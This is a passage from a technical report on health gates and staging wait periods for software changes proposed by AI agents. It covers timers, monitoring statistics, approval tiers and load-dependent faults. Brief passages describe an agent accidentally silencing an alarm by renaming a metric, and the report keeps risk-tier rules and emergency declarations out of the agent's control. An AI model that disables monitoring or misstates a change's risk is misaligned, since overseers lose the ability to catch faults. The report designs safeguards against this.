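Slack's method finds sudden changes but can miss the slow ones that a healthy period is largely meant to find. If memory use climbs in a straight line for the whole three hours, the latest reading exceeds the average by half the total rise, and the standard deviation is the total rise divided by √12. The z-score is therefore √12 / 2, or about 1.7, however steep the climb. It never reaches 3 because the average climbs along with the readings. The method may be acceptable at Slack, where the next deployment is less than an hour away, but it is a poor way to monitor eight hours in staging.

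To tell whether a change caused a problem, the team keeps the old version running next to the new one as a baseline, sends both the same traffic, and compares them throughout. If memory rises in both, the cause is probably the traffic or the environment. If it rises only in the new version, the change caused it. Amazon's one-machine test in gamma comes close to this setup.

The shop could do this with its two staging copies, but it would then miss its own connection fault. That fault can appear only when both copies use the new limit, because together they can then exceed the 133 connections that the scaled-down staging database accepts. With one copy on each version, they can open at most 120. Because the copies share a database, a new version that overloads it will also slow down the old version, making the difference between them smaller. Running the old version in a separate small environment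 avoids both problems but requires a second database.

Fixed limits remain useful where they reflect a physical or contractual limit, such as a full disk, a database's maximum connections, or a response time promised to customers. Slack keeps some fixed limits but treats them as low-confidence signals. It raises a limit when the average for comparable hours today, yesterday and a week ago is already higher, and it stops a deployment only after five readings in a row exceed the adjusted limit.

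### Why missing data counts as a failure

If a service crashes and serves no requests, it produces no failed requests. Its error rate is zero divided by zero, which many dashboards show as zero. A gate that checks only for bad readings would pass the crashed service.

AI-proposed changes can cause such gaps by accident. An agent tidying up the order service might rename the counter that records failed payments. The alarm still monitors the old name, so it receives no data and never goes off again, even though every other signal is good.

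When all readings in a period are identical, the standard deviation is zero and the z-score is undefined, so Slack's ReleaseBot records a z-score of zero and treats the metric as normal. This is reasonable for a busy service whose errors really are steady. In staging, however, a metric that stays flat for hours could equally mean that the monitoring software has stopped updating, so each metric also needs a check that fresh readings are arriving. AWS covers part of this by rolling back when a service's request count suddenly drops to zero.

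The gate should open only when there is evidence of good health, and an absence of reported failures should not be enough. GitOps Promoter, a promotion tool from the open-source Argo project, works this way. According to its *Gating Promotions*, each required check must have a record marked "success" for the exact version being promoted. If the software behind a check has crashed, no such record appears and the change is not promoted.

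Hours when a metric's alarm is muted shouldn't count toward the healthy period either. Slack lets people silence a metric for three hours when they expect it to change, which would leave more than a third of an eight-hour healthy period without evidence on that metric.

### What the timer counts

A timer can measure the time since deployment, the time a version has continuously occupied staging, or the time it has been continuously healthy there. The three are equal when nothing goes wrong. Only the last is a healthy period as this report defines it, and neither of the two tools below measures it by default.

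Kargo's `requiredSoakTime` setting specifies how long a version must stay in the earlier environment without interruption before Kargo allows automatic or manual promotion. Its developers say soak time is "not technically a verification feature". Verification is a separate process that starts after each promotion, runs the tests the team has defined, and ends with a pass or a failure. According to the *v1.2.0* release notes, which introduced soak time, a version needs both soak time and verification.

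Suppose the shop sets an eight-hour soak and a ten-minute verification, and the tests pass at 09:10. If the error rate rises sharply at 13:20, neither setting is documented to reset the timer or withdraw the pass. To cover the whole period, the team can run an eight-hour verification job that queries the monitoring system every minute and fails at the first bad or missing result.

Kargo holds back other promotions to an environment while a verification is in progress there, so a newer version has to wait. The documentation describes no such hold during the soak time alone, so a newer version can replace the older one partway through, ending the older version's continuous time in the environment.

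GitOps Promoter's timer, `TimedCommitStatus`, counts from the moment of deployment. An example in GitOps Promoter's *Timed Commit Status Controller* requires two hours in development and eight in staging. (It also sets 24 hours in production, which blocks nothing because no environment follows.) A newer version resets the timer to zero. Poor health does not reset it, so unhealthy time still counts toward the wait. The example adds a second gate to check health, which blocks promotion while the application is unhealthy. GitOps Promoter's *Argo CD Commit Status Controller* explains that this gate uses the definition of a healthy application from Argo CD, a program that keeps a running system in line with a stored description of it.

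A team can add a stricter check within GitOps Promoter, which can query an outside system every minute for as long as a version is deployed. If the shop's monitoring system returns success only when that version has been healthy for eight hours without interruption, it measures the required healthy period and the built-in timer serves as a backup.

For example, the shop's pipeline deploys a change to staging at 09:00 under the eight-hour gate. At 13:20 an alarm goes off because test orders are failing. The version moves to failed, and its four hours and twenty minutes don't count toward the next version's eight hours. The agent reads the results and corrects the change, and the pipeline deploys the new version at 14:00. No further check fails and enough test orders go through, so the corrected version becomes eligible at 22:00, ignoring deployment time.

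The following table shows when the first version could have gone to production if nobody had corrected anything and the failures had stopped by themselves at 13:35.

| Rule | Effect of the 13:20 alarm | Earliest promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Kargo: eight-hour soak, ten-minute verification at the start | None | 17:00 |
| GitOps Promoter: eight-hour timer and a health gate | Blocks promotion until 13:35, if the health gate detects the fault at all | 17:00 |
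| Eight hours of continuous good health | The version fails, and an owner of the gate may restart it from zero | 21:35, if restarted at 13:35 |
| Amazon's bake-time rule, applied to staging | The pipeline rolls the version back | None for this deployment |

Under the first two rules, a version that failed for 15 minutes reaches production at the same time as one that never failed. This defeats much of the purpose of a long wait, which is meant partly to catch intermittent faults.

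Resetting the timer for every newer version can keep changes from reaching production when agents produce many of them. GitOps Promoter's example uses a two-hour timer in development and an eight-hour timer in staging. If promotion into staging is automatic and an agent completes a change every three hours, each change passes development and then replaces its predecessor in staging after three hours. The eight-hour timer never runs out, so nothing reaches production. The tool also keeps the timer's check pending while another promotion into that environment is waiting, even if the eight hours are over. The team has to keep new changes out of staging during a healthy period and let them queue, or combine several changes into one version.

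The corrected version in the example became eligible at 22:00, which is a bad time to release it. AWS does not let its pipelines start production deployments at night, at weekends or on office holidays, because engineers take longer to respond then. Many of its teams also exclude Fridays and late afternoons. The shop's change would wait until the next morning with the checks still active. By 09:00 it would have run for nineteen hours. An agent can submit changes at any hour, so the shop could start healthy periods at midnight and have eligible versions ready when its engineers arrive.

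### Who approves the promotion

The simplest promotion rule is to release every eligible version automatically. Amazon's pipelines do this, and Slack's experience with people watching dashboards suggests that a person looking at the same charts adds little. But at Amazon, a colleague approves every change before it enters the pipeline. If an AI reviewer approved the change, or nobody did, automatic promotion can release it to customers before any person has looked at it.

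A second possibility is to require a person's approval after the gate. The approver can consider risks that no signal covers, such as a listed difference between staging and production that has no compensating measure. The weakness is that an approver who sees eight hours of good readings will be inclined to approve. It is better to ask for that judgement while the version is still running in staging. Automated tests run first, so that people don't spend time on changes that fail within minutes. A reviewer then reads the change during the healthy period, so the review and the healthy period finish on the same day. The approval has to name the version's digest, so that a corrected version needs a new approval.

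AWS's guidance for running AI agents, the Agentic AI Lens, lists human sign-off for all changes as a mistake, because it causes queues and gives people a reason to bypass the process. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* instead sorts changes into three tiers. Low-risk changes need only automated validation. Medium-risk changes also need a colleague's review, and high-risk changes need approval from several people, including a technical lead and a business owner.

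The examples in the guidance concern changes to an agent itself. Minor rewording of its instructions is low risk, connecting it to a new tool is medium, and giving it more autonomy or replacing its model is high. A team has to translate them for changes that an agent proposes to something else. For the shop, the result might look like this:

| Tier | Examples | Needed besides a pass at the health gate |
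|---|---|---|
| Low | Wording on a help page; more detail in a log | Nothing |
| Medium | The connection limit; a new database query; a cache | Review by one person who did not start the change |
| High | Deleting data; access rights; payments; the pipeline or the gate | Approval by a technical lead and by the person responsible for that part of the business |

The change to the connection limit is one line long, so sorting by size would have put it in the lowest tier. It belongs in a higher tier because it affects a database that other parts of the system share. The pipeline should assign the tier based on the files and resources a change touches, using rules the agent can't edit, and should ignore the agent's description of the risk.

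AWS also recommends a time limit on approvals, after which a low-risk change may pass automatically and a higher-risk one goes to a substitute approver. The shop doesn't need the automatic pass, since its low tier requires no approver. In the other tiers, a change should never pass just because nobody responded in time.

### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported a different kind of approval rule at Amazon's retail business, based on who made the change. According to the summary in *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026), Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge of the shopping site's technology, wrote to staff that more senior engineers would have to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that four serious incidents had hit the site in a single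 week, one of which kept customers from checking out for six hours. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* points out that Amazon had always reviewed code, so the reported novelty was a separate approval for AI-assisted work.

Amazon denies that the rule exists. On 11 March, it said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false, according to *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026). It also told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers do not need a senior colleague's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Amazon says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, it says, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems then let the error spread further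 than they should have.

NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported a broader measure, a 90-day safety reset for about 335 of the retail systems that can directly affect customers. It quotes Treadwell announcing temporary practices that would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the business. Amazon's denial concerns approvals for engineers who use AI tools, so both accounts could be accurate if the extra friction applied to all changes to important systems, with or without AI. Treadwell may instead have announced a sign-off rule that never took effect, and the public record doesn't show whether either explanation is right.

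A rule based on the affected system would be better than one based on whether AI helped with the change. AI involvement is hard to establish afterwards, and engineers who want to avoid a queue have a reason not to mention it. In the one incident that Amazon connects to AI, a person acted on a tool's bad advice, so a check for AI-written code would have found none. A check triggered by the system's importance would still have applied.

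### Urgent fixes

The gate will sometimes stand between customers and the repair they need. Kargo has a quick way around it. If someone manually approves a version for production, it becomes available there at once, whether or not it has passed verification or completed its soak time. Amazon's pipelines keep all the steps and shorten the waits between them, as described earlier. This is safer, since people write urgent fixes under pressure and the tests may be the only second look they get. The shop could adapt Amazon's practice as follows:

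1. Consider a rollback first. The previous version has already run in production, so returning to it needs no new healthy period.
2. If only a new fix will do, ask an experienced engineer who did not write it to review the change, how urgent it is and what harm it could do. An agent may write the fix but cannot declare the emergency.
3. Hold back all other changes, and reduce the fix to the smallest one that solves the problem.
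4. Send it through the usual build, tests and staging environment. One of the gate's owners cuts the timer, for example from eight hours to thirty minutes, but keeps every signal and the full request count. The team sends test orders faster to reach that count in time.
5. Override the block on releasing during an active production alarm, if the fix is meant to end that alarm. Leave the other conditions in force.
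6. Release the fix to a small share of production first, with someone watching and ready to roll it back.
7. Leave the same version in staging for the rest of the eight hours. If a check fails there, treat it as a warning about production. Afterwards, restore the timer and record who shortened it and why.

The fourth step keeps the part of the gate that a team can speed up, since five hundred test orders exercise much the same code in thirty minutes as in eight hours. Slow memory leaks and faults in nightly jobs will not show up in the shorter time. The seventh step is meant to catch some of those faults after the fix is serving customers.

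## How long the healthy period should be

An eight-hour healthy period is convenient because it fits into a night or a working day, but it may not be long enough for a fault to appear. For many faults, the number of requests that staging serves matters more than the number of hours. Other faults depend on elapsed time and need a different calculation. Each extra hour also delays every change waiting behind the one in staging, and agents can produce changes much faster than a gate can pass them.

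### What a run without failures shows

Suppose a change contains a fault that makes each request fail with probability p, independently of the others. A single request avoids the fault with probability 1 − p, so the probability that n requests in a row all avoid it is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

where e is about 2.718. The approximation is close when p is small. The product pn is the average number of failures in a run of that length. If a run would contain one failure on average, the team still has a 37% chance of seeing none. If it would contain three, that chance falls to about 5%.

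A clean run also puts an upper limit on p, the chance that a request triggers the fault. If n requests produce no failures, the team can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n, because a more frequent fault would leave a run of that length clean less than 5% of the time. This limits how often the fault could occur, but it does not mean the change has a 95% chance of being sound. Engineers call the method zero-failure testing. According to *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024), tests with few runs are common for specialised products because each run can be very expensive. Requests to a web service cost almost nothing by comparison, so a software team can afford thousands or millions.

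The online shop places one test order a minute, or 480 during its eight-hour healthy period. If they all succeed, the shop can be 95% confident that the change breaks fewer than one order in 160. A change that breaks one order in 200 would still have a 9% chance of passing. The minimum of 100 requests that AWS gives as an example is a weaker test, because it excludes only faults that hit more than 3% of calls to an operation. AWS uses that minimum for a more modest purpose, to make it likely that requests have exercised all the new code.

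Rarer faults take far more traffic to detect. Suppose the shop's product search handles 5,000 requests a second in production and one a second in staging, and a change adds a fault that makes one search in a million fail. In 24 hours, staging serves 86,400 searches. The average number of failures is 0.0864, so a staging run of that length misses the fault about 92% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing the fault in staging takes three million searches, or about 35 days. In production, the same fault occurs about every 200 seconds.

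The following table shows how long a 95% chance of seeing a fault takes at different levels of traffic.

| The fault hits | Requests needed | At one a minute | At one a second | At 5,000 a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 request in 100 | 300 | 5 hours | 5 minutes | Under a second |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 21 days | 8 hours 20 minutes | 6 seconds |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 5.7 years | 35 days | 10 minutes |

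Extending the search service's healthy period from 24 hours to 48 lowers the chance of missing the one-in-a-million fault only from 92% to 84%. Sending 100 searches a second for the original 24 hours lowers it to about 0.02%. For rare faults, the number of requests is therefore a better measure of the evidence than the length of the healthy period.

The team sets the count by choosing the highest fault rate it is willing to miss and dividing three by that rate. A failed search is a small nuisance, and a failure rate of one in a million would mean 432 failures a day out of 432 million searches. Charging a customer twice is much worse, so the shop might want to rule out a fault that double-charges one payment in 10,000, which takes 30,000 test payments. For ordinary orders, it might accept missing a fault that affects one in 1,000, which takes 3,000 test orders, or five hours in staging at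 ten orders a minute.

Another way to shorten the wait is to make the fault more likely. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017) calculates how many clean test runs would confirm a fix for an intermittent bug. If the bug appeared in 1% of runs before the fix, 99% confidence takes 458 clean runs, but if a more targeted test makes the bug appear in 30% of runs, thirteen are enough. The book adds that thirteen clean runs show only that the fix made some improvement. The equivalent for a staging gate is to slow the simulated warehouse's replies or lower the database's connection limit, so that conditions rare in production occur all the time.

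### Where the calculation is too optimistic

The 3/n formula assumes that failures are independent, staging traffic resembles production traffic, and the gate detects every failure. If any of these assumptions is wrong, a clean run is usually weaker evidence than the formula implies.

Failures often come in clusters. Suppose a new version fails every request for 90 seconds whenever the database restarts, which happens once a month. At one request a second, that averages three failures a day, so the formula gives a 24-hour run only a 5% chance of missing the fault. But 29 days out of 30 have no restart, so the run actually misses the fault about 97% of the time.

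Staging requests can also be too easy, which *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) gives as one reason a long run without failures can mislead. If the shop's test order is always one blue shirt sent to the same address, 480 of these orders provide little more evidence about orders with two discount codes than a single one does, because a fault either affects that test order or it doesn't. The team gets closer to 480 separate trials by varying the items, addresses and payment methods in the same proportions as real customers' orders.

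The same paper considers a faulty test oracle, the part of a test that decides whether a result is correct. If the oracle accepts wrong answers, more requests don't help. Health gates have a related weakness, because they often check error rates instead of individual errors. At one request a second, a single failure in a five-minute window is an error rate of 0.33%. If the gate tolerates 1%, a version could hit the one-in-a-million fault during the healthy period and still pass. To catch rare faults, the gate has to count individual failures over the whole period, and a person or an agent has to find the cause of each one. This is only practical if staging has few other failures. If an unreliable network causes one staging request in 10,000 to fail, a day's traffic contains about nine such failures, and one more will not stand out.

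The paper concludes that an assessor needs more evidence to rule out these less welcome explanations for a clean run. A team can get some by deploying a deliberately broken version to staging, such as one that loses a known share of orders, and checking that the gate blocks it. The team should break something its testers didn't have in mind when they wrote the test orders. Otherwise, the exercise will only confirm that the gate can find the faults they expected.

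### Faults that depend on the clock

Some faults appear only at particular times, however many requests staging serves. An eight-hour healthy period that starts at a random time has a 1-in-3 chance of including a given daily job and a 1-in-21 chance of including a given weekly one. A 24-hour period includes every daily job but has only a 1-in-7 chance of including a given weekly one. If the shop starts its eight-hour periods at midnight to have versions ready in the morning, they will include the nightly stock count but miss everything scheduled for the afternoon.

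Waiting a month for the monthly invoices is impractical and would rarely be necessary. The pipeline can run the stock count, the weekly supplier orders and the invoices on demand during the healthy period, using staging data that looks like the end of a month. It can also run them while test orders are arriving, as would happen in production. The gate then needs a list of jobs that must finish successfully, in addition to its hours and request counts.

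Expiry dates need a similar approach. A digital certificate, which lets one service prove its identity to another, might last 90 days. If an agent installs a new one without setting up automatic renewal, the service will work normally for 90 days and then lose its connections all at once. Any reasonable healthy period would end long before then. A direct check can read the expiry date and confirm that something will renew the certificate in time. The team can also issue certificates in staging that last only an hour, so an eight-hour healthy period includes several renewals. It can shorten the lifetimes of login tokens and cached data too, as long as it records all these settings among the differences between staging and production.

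### Catching a leak before memory runs out

A leak is a fault in which a program keeps taking memory, or another limited resource, and doesn't give it back. Suppose a change leaks 20 MB an hour in staging, and each copy of the service has 2 GB to spare. A staging copy can run for 100 hours before running out. After a 24-hour gate it has used 480 MB, less than a quarter of the spare memory, and no alarm on the level of memory use has gone off. If the leak grows with traffic, and each production copy handles 50 times as many requests as a staging copy, each production copy leaks 1,000 MB an hour and runs out in two hours.

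Waiting for the memory to run out in staging would take more than four days. A much quicker test is to fit a straight line to the memory readings and check whether it slopes upward. Comparing the last hour with the first, as described earlier, is a rough version of this test that ignores the readings in between.

How long the test takes depends on how much memory use varies for other reasons. Suppose the hourly readings scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 100 MB, five times the hourly leak. For n hourly readings, the standard error of the slope, a measure of its uncertainty, is

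scatter / √(n(n² − 1) / 12)

With eight hourly readings, the uncertainty in the slope is about 15 MB an hour, so a measured slope of 20 MB an hour could easily be chance. With 24 readings, the uncertainty falls to about 3 MB an hour, and a slope of 20 is nearly seven times that. Tripling the length of the gate makes the slope about five times as precise because it adds readings and spreads them over a longer period. A 24-hour gate is therefore much better at detecting this leak than an eight-hour one, even though both end long before the memory runs out.

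The calculation assumes that the scatter in one hour is unrelated to the scatter in the next. Many programs break this assumption because they let memory build up and then clear it all at once, so the healthy period has to cover several of these cycles before the slope is reliable. A cache also looks like a leak while it fills, but its memory use levels off once it is full, so the gate can leave the first few hours out of the fit.

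The team then needs to estimate the slope in production from the slope in staging. It can double the test traffic for a few hours to see whether the slope doubles too. If it does, the leak depends on requests, and the team multiplies the original slope by the ratio of production traffic to staging traffic. If the slope stays the same, the leak depends on time, and the staging slope applies to production unchanged. Dividing the spare memory by the production slope gives the time to failure, which the team can compare with how long a copy normally runs between restarts. The same test works for disk space, open connections and queue length.

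### Azure's gate of variable length

Microsoft's cloud database, Azure SQL Database, has long used a waiting period that depends on how much evidence has been collected. Its automatic tuning service, which Microsoft says is based on AI and machine learning, can create and remove indexes without human approval. An index is a lookup structure that lets a database find rows without reading a whole table. A good index speeds up some queries, but every index adds a little work whenever the data changes.

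After making a change, the service checks how the affected queries perform for between 30 minutes and 72 hours, taking longer for queries that run less often. It reverses the change as soon as it detects a regression, and also reverses it if performance doesn't improve significantly. This test is stricter than a health gate, which passes any change that does no harm. The shop could use the stricter test for performance tuning. Its agent raised the connection limit to shorten the wait for a connection, so if that wait is no shorter in staging under realistic test traffic, there is no reason to accept the risk of a higher limit.

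*Automatic Index Management in Azure SQL Database* (2018) describes a service that checked each new index by comparing the processor time of queries before and after they began using it. The check ended after three days, or earlier if the service had analysed all of the relevant workload. If the service had found no regression by then, it did not review the index again. A three-day check has about a one-in-ten chance of including a job that runs once a month, so an index that slows a large month-end update could pass and stay in place.

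Azure's method does not transfer directly to staging because it runs on the live database, where customers supply the queries, and a staging team has to generate its own. The shop could still base the length on evidence by continuing the healthy period until every operation the change affects has reached its request count and every required job has finished, with a minimum of one hour and a maximum of three days. A change to the order page might finish within hours, while one to a rarely used refund form would take longer unless the team sent extra refund requests. If a change reaches the maximum without enough requests, it should go to a person for review rather than pass automatically.

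According to Microsoft's documentation, the service doesn't automatically validate or reverse a change if someone applies one of its recommendations by running the database commands by hand.

### What the waiting costs

If the shop's agents produce 60 changes a day and its eight-hour gate passes three batches a day, each batch has to hold 20 changes. Suppose 2% of changes are bad, independently of each other, and the gate catches every bad one. A batch of 20 passes only if all its changes are good, and the probability of that is 0.98^20, or about 67%. On average, about one batch a day fails, and only about 40 of the day's 60 changes get through on the first attempt. Larger batches would fail more often, since about 64% of batches of 50 would contain a bad change.

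The team then has to find which of the 20 changes caused the failure. If the error messages don't make it obvious, the team can test half of the batch, then half of whichever part contains the fault, and so on. This takes up to five rounds of eight hours each, which could occupy the only staging environment for 40 hours. With a new failure arriving about once a day, the queue would keep growing. The delay is usually shorter, since a round can end as soon as the fault reappears, and any part that completes a clean healthy period can go to production. Intermittent faults make the search harder, because a part that still contains the fault may run cleanly for eight hours.

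The assumed 2% rate of bad changes is probably too low. For the *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development*, Google's DORA research programme asked software professionals what share of their changes to production degraded the service and needed a fix. Only 8.5% of respondents put it at 2% or less. The most common answer, from 26%, was between 8% and 16%. These figures are people's own estimates and count harm in production, after whatever checks each team already had, so they don't show how many changes would fail in staging. But if 10% of changes were bad, 88% of batches of 20 would fail.

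Restarting the timer whenever a new change arrives, as can happen with Kargo's soak time, is even less workable. If changes arrive at random, one an hour on average, the probability that a given change goes eight hours without another arriving is e^(−8), or about 3 in 10,000. The average wait for the first such gap is about four months. At 60 changes a day, the probability falls to about 2 in a billion. A team of people can use this rule for years without noticing the problem because they stop work every night, which leaves a gap that disappears when agents work around the clock.

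Amazon found a similar problem with limiting the hours in which its pipelines may start a release. If the window is too short, according to AWS, changes pile up while it is closed, and the next deployment is more likely to include one that causes trouble.

### Batches, parallel copies and shorter gates

The shop could avoid batches by giving each change its own staging environment. Sixty changes running for eight hours each need 480 hours a day, or 20 environments running constantly. A failure would then point to a single change, and only 2% of runs would fail. But this would be expensive, and each change would run only with the current production version, not with the other changes. If 20 changes pass separately and the shop then merges them, the version that reaches production has never run anywhere. For example, one change might add a retry after each failed payment while another shortens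 the time limit for payments. Each could be harmless alone, but together they might charge customers twice.

A compromise is to run each change alone for a short time, then combine those that pass into a batch for the full eight hours. Sixty half-hour runs a day take 30 hours of environment time, which two extra environments can handle. If the short runs catch three-quarters of the bad changes, the share of bad changes among the rest falls from 2% to about 0.5%, and only about one batch in ten fails. The short runs will help least with slow-developing faults, which the long wait is meant to find.

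The shop could also shorten the gate for low-risk changes, using the tiers that already decide who must approve them. Suppose 40 of the 60 daily changes are low-risk and run alone for 30 minutes each. The other 20 fit into three batches of about seven, and about 13% of those batches fail. At one request a second, a half-hour run includes 1,800 requests, which is enough to rule out only faults that hit more than one request in 600. The team should therefore send requests faster to make up for the shorter run. Sorting changes correctly by risk also matters more with a short gate, because half an hour alone in staging would be a very poor test for a change like the connection limit.

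The following table compares these arrangements for 60 changes a day, 2% of them bad.

| Arrangement | Staging environments | Runs that fail | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batches of 20 for eight hours | 1 | 33% | A failure doesn't identify the bad change |
| Each change alone for eight hours | 20 | 2% | Changes first run together in production |
| Each change alone for 30 minutes, then batches of 20 for eight hours | 3 | 1.5% of short runs, 10% of batches | Depends on most faults appearing early |
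| Low-risk changes alone for 30 minutes, the rest in batches of seven for eight hours | 2 | Up to 2% of short runs, 13% of batches | Depends on sorting changes correctly |

Most teams with this many changes can sensibly start with the short run followed by a batch, because it adds only two environments and still tests the combined version. They can add a shorter gate for low-risk changes once they have evidence that they can reliably tell which changes are low-risk.

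Separate pipelines can also reduce the queue. A typical small service at AWS might have one pipeline for application code and others for infrastructure, operating-system patches, configuration and operators' tools, so a code change that fails its tests does not hold up an infrastructure change. With staging-first promotion, each pipeline would also need its own environment or a turn in a shared one, because two changes running in the same environment share a healthy period even if they came from different pipelines.

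### How many changes, and how good they are

Sixty changes a day is a heavy load for most teams. CircleCI (2026), which sells software for building and testing code, analysed 28 million automated workflows from September 2025. The average number of daily runs grew by 59% in a year, but the median team's grew by only 4%. Even the busiest 5% of teams ran 13.4 workflows a day, up from 6.8. A workflow run is not the same as a change arriving in staging, and agents have become more capable since then. Still, a team with 13 changes a day could put them through an eight-hour gate in batches of four or five. If 2% of changes were bad, fewer than one batch in ten would fail.

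Growth was much larger at one company that promoted AI heavily. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Average pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09, and the company's total volume rose by a factor of 3.1. The researchers attribute only part of this to AI. Their main estimate is that a developer's own output rose by a factor of about 1.46, though they are more certain that it rose than of how much.

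Quality did not visibly fall. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier ones declined slightly, and in the two weeks after merging AI-written work, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their measures don't cover defects, incidents or code that is hard to maintain. Reversals per developer also rose 1.4 times, more slowly than pull requests, but still creating more work for whoever handles them. Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.

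Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, reports worse results. Its *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* compares findings from two years. In 2025, Faros associated heavy AI use with 98% more merged pull requests per developer and 9% more bugs. In 2026, with data from 22,000 developers, it associated heavy use with 16.2% more pull requests, 54% more bugs and 242.7% more production incidents per pull request. Faros' *AI is making engineers faster. So why does everything feel slower?* labels its throughput figures as the change from low to high AI adoption. If the same applies to bugs and incidents, those increases may partly reflect other differences between light and heavy users, such as the age of their systems or how carefully they record incidents. The two years' samples also differ, so the fall from 98% to 16.2% does not show that AI's effect on output is shrinking.

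The DORA survey supports parts of both accounts. Among nearly 5,000 respondents, people who used, relied on and trusted AI more reported faster delivery and better code, but also less stable releases. A year earlier, DORA had associated AI adoption with both slower delivery and less stable releases. Google also tested whether AI adoption reduces the harm that unstable releases do, as it might if teams could fix problems faster, and found no evidence that it does. The survey relies on self-reports, and Google sells AI coding tools.

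Faros and DORA disagree about whether good engineering practice protects a team. DORA argues that AI amplifies an organisation's existing strengths and weaknesses, but Faros found the same deterioration in organisations that had performed well before they adopted AI. This is not good evidence against gates, because "performed well" covers many practices, and neither source separates teams that hold changes in staging from teams that don't. He et al. studied a single company and did not examine its release process either. None of these figures isolates the effect of a gate or of a longer healthy period.

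A higher volume of changes can by itself cause a larger share of batches to fail at the gate. Suppose the shop's output had grown 3.1 times, as that company's did, to reach 60 changes a day. Its batches would have grown from six or seven changes to 20. If 2% of changes were bad throughout, the share of failed batches would have risen from about 12% to 33%, even though the agents' changes were no worse than those people used to write.

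The shop can use its own records to check whether eight hours is longer than necessary. For each version that fails, the pipeline stores how long it had been running, how many requests it had served and which signal caught the fault. If 38 of the last 40 failures came within two hours, the other six hours caught two faults. The shop can then weigh the harm those two would have done to customers against delaying every change by six hours. If both were slow leaks, a better trend test might catch them sooner. The records can't show what a longer period would have caught, so the shop should occasionally keep a version running in a spare staging environment for several days after promoting it and see whether anything else fails.

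## Faults that appear only under production load

Several more days in staging may expose a slow leak, but they cannot expose a fault that needs more traffic than staging ever carries. Suppose a service locks up whenever it receives more than 1,000 requests a second, and staging sends it ten. The service would pass an eight-hour gate or even a year-long one, which would include about 315 million requests. The calculation for rare faults assumed that every request has the same small chance of failing, so enough requests eventually produce a failure. Here, the chance of failure depends on the request rate, and at staging's rate it is zero.

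The shop's connection limit was a fault of this kind, because orders failed only once thirty busy copies tried to open more than 2,000 connections. Other mechanisms also create thresholds but leave different traces in staging, so it helps to know which one a change might affect before choosing a test.

### Contention for locks

A program usually runs many threads, which are sequences of work that proceed side by side. If two threads might change the same data at once, such as the number of shirts in stock, programmers protect the data with a lock. Only one thread can hold the lock at a time, and the others wait. If each request holds the lock for one millisecond, the program cannot handle more than 1,000 requests a second, however many processors it has.

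Waiting begins well before that limit. If requests arrive at random and hold the lock for randomly varying times, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time a request spends waiting for the lock and holding it:

T = s / (1 − λs)

Here s is the average holding time and λ is the number of requests a second. With a holding time of one millisecond, the results are:

| Requests a second | Share of the time the lock is in use | Average time per request |
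|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.01 ms |
| 500 | 50% | 2 ms |
| 900 | 90% | 10 ms |
| 990 | 99% | 100 ms |
| 1,000 or more | 100% | Grows until requests time out |

Suppose a change doubles the holding time from half a millisecond to one millisecond. In staging, at ten requests a second, each response takes about half a millisecond longer, which few health gates would detect. But the service's maximum throughput has fallen from 2,000 requests a second to 1,000.

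A more powerful machine can make this worse. Threads waiting for a lock often check it repeatedly, which uses processor time and slows the thread that holds it. Up to seven threads can do this at once on a machine with eight processor cores, and up to 95 on a machine with 96. If each waiting thread slows the holder by 1%, the one-millisecond holding time becomes 1.07 milliseconds on the small machine and 1.95 on the large one. The small machine can then handle about 935 requests a second and the large one about 513. The 1% is invented, but the example shows why passing a load test on modest hardware doesn't guarantee success on better hardware.

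### Exhausted pools and queues

Services also have fixed pools of resources that requests share, such as database connections or worker threads. The average number in use equals the number of requests a second multiplied by the average time each request holds one. Suppose a service has 50 workers and each request occupies one for a tenth of a second. At 300 requests a second, an average of 30 workers are busy. An agent then adds a fraud check that doubles the time to a fifth of a second. Production now needs 60 workers but has only 50. In staging, at ten requests a second, the average number of busy workers rises from one to two.

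Fifty workers can now finish 250 requests a second, so the queue grows by 50 every second. After a minute, 3,000 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait twelve seconds. If customers give up after ten seconds, the workers spend their time on abandoned requests. Raising the queue's size limit only delays the first visible error.

Staging can warn of this fault with almost no extra work if the gate checks the number of busy workers as well as errors and response times. Production has 30 times the traffic, so two busy workers in staging imply about 60 in production. The estimate is too low if requests also get slower under load, as they do when they compete for a lock.

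### Work that grows faster than the number of machines

On 11 December 2024, an outage severely disrupted OpenAI's ChatGPT, API and video generator, Sora, for more than four hours. In its post-mortem, OpenAI traced the outage to a new service that collected measurements from its clusters, the groups of machines that run its products. Engineers had tested the service in a staging cluster the day before and seen no problems.

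OpenAI manages its clusters with Kubernetes, software that decides which program runs on which machine. The Kubernetes control plane makes and records these decisions. The new service ran on every machine, or node, and made each one send requests to the control plane. Adding nodes increased both the number of requests and the work needed to handle each one.

In a simplified example, each node creates as many units of work for the control plane as there are nodes in the cluster. A cluster of 50 nodes creates 2,500 units, and a cluster of 5,000 nodes creates 25 million, which is 10,000 times as much work for 100 times as many nodes. If the control plane can handle a million units in the time available, the small cluster uses 0.25% of that capacity, and trouble starts at 1,000 nodes. OpenAI does not give real figures, but it writes that the problem was specific to clusters above a certain size.

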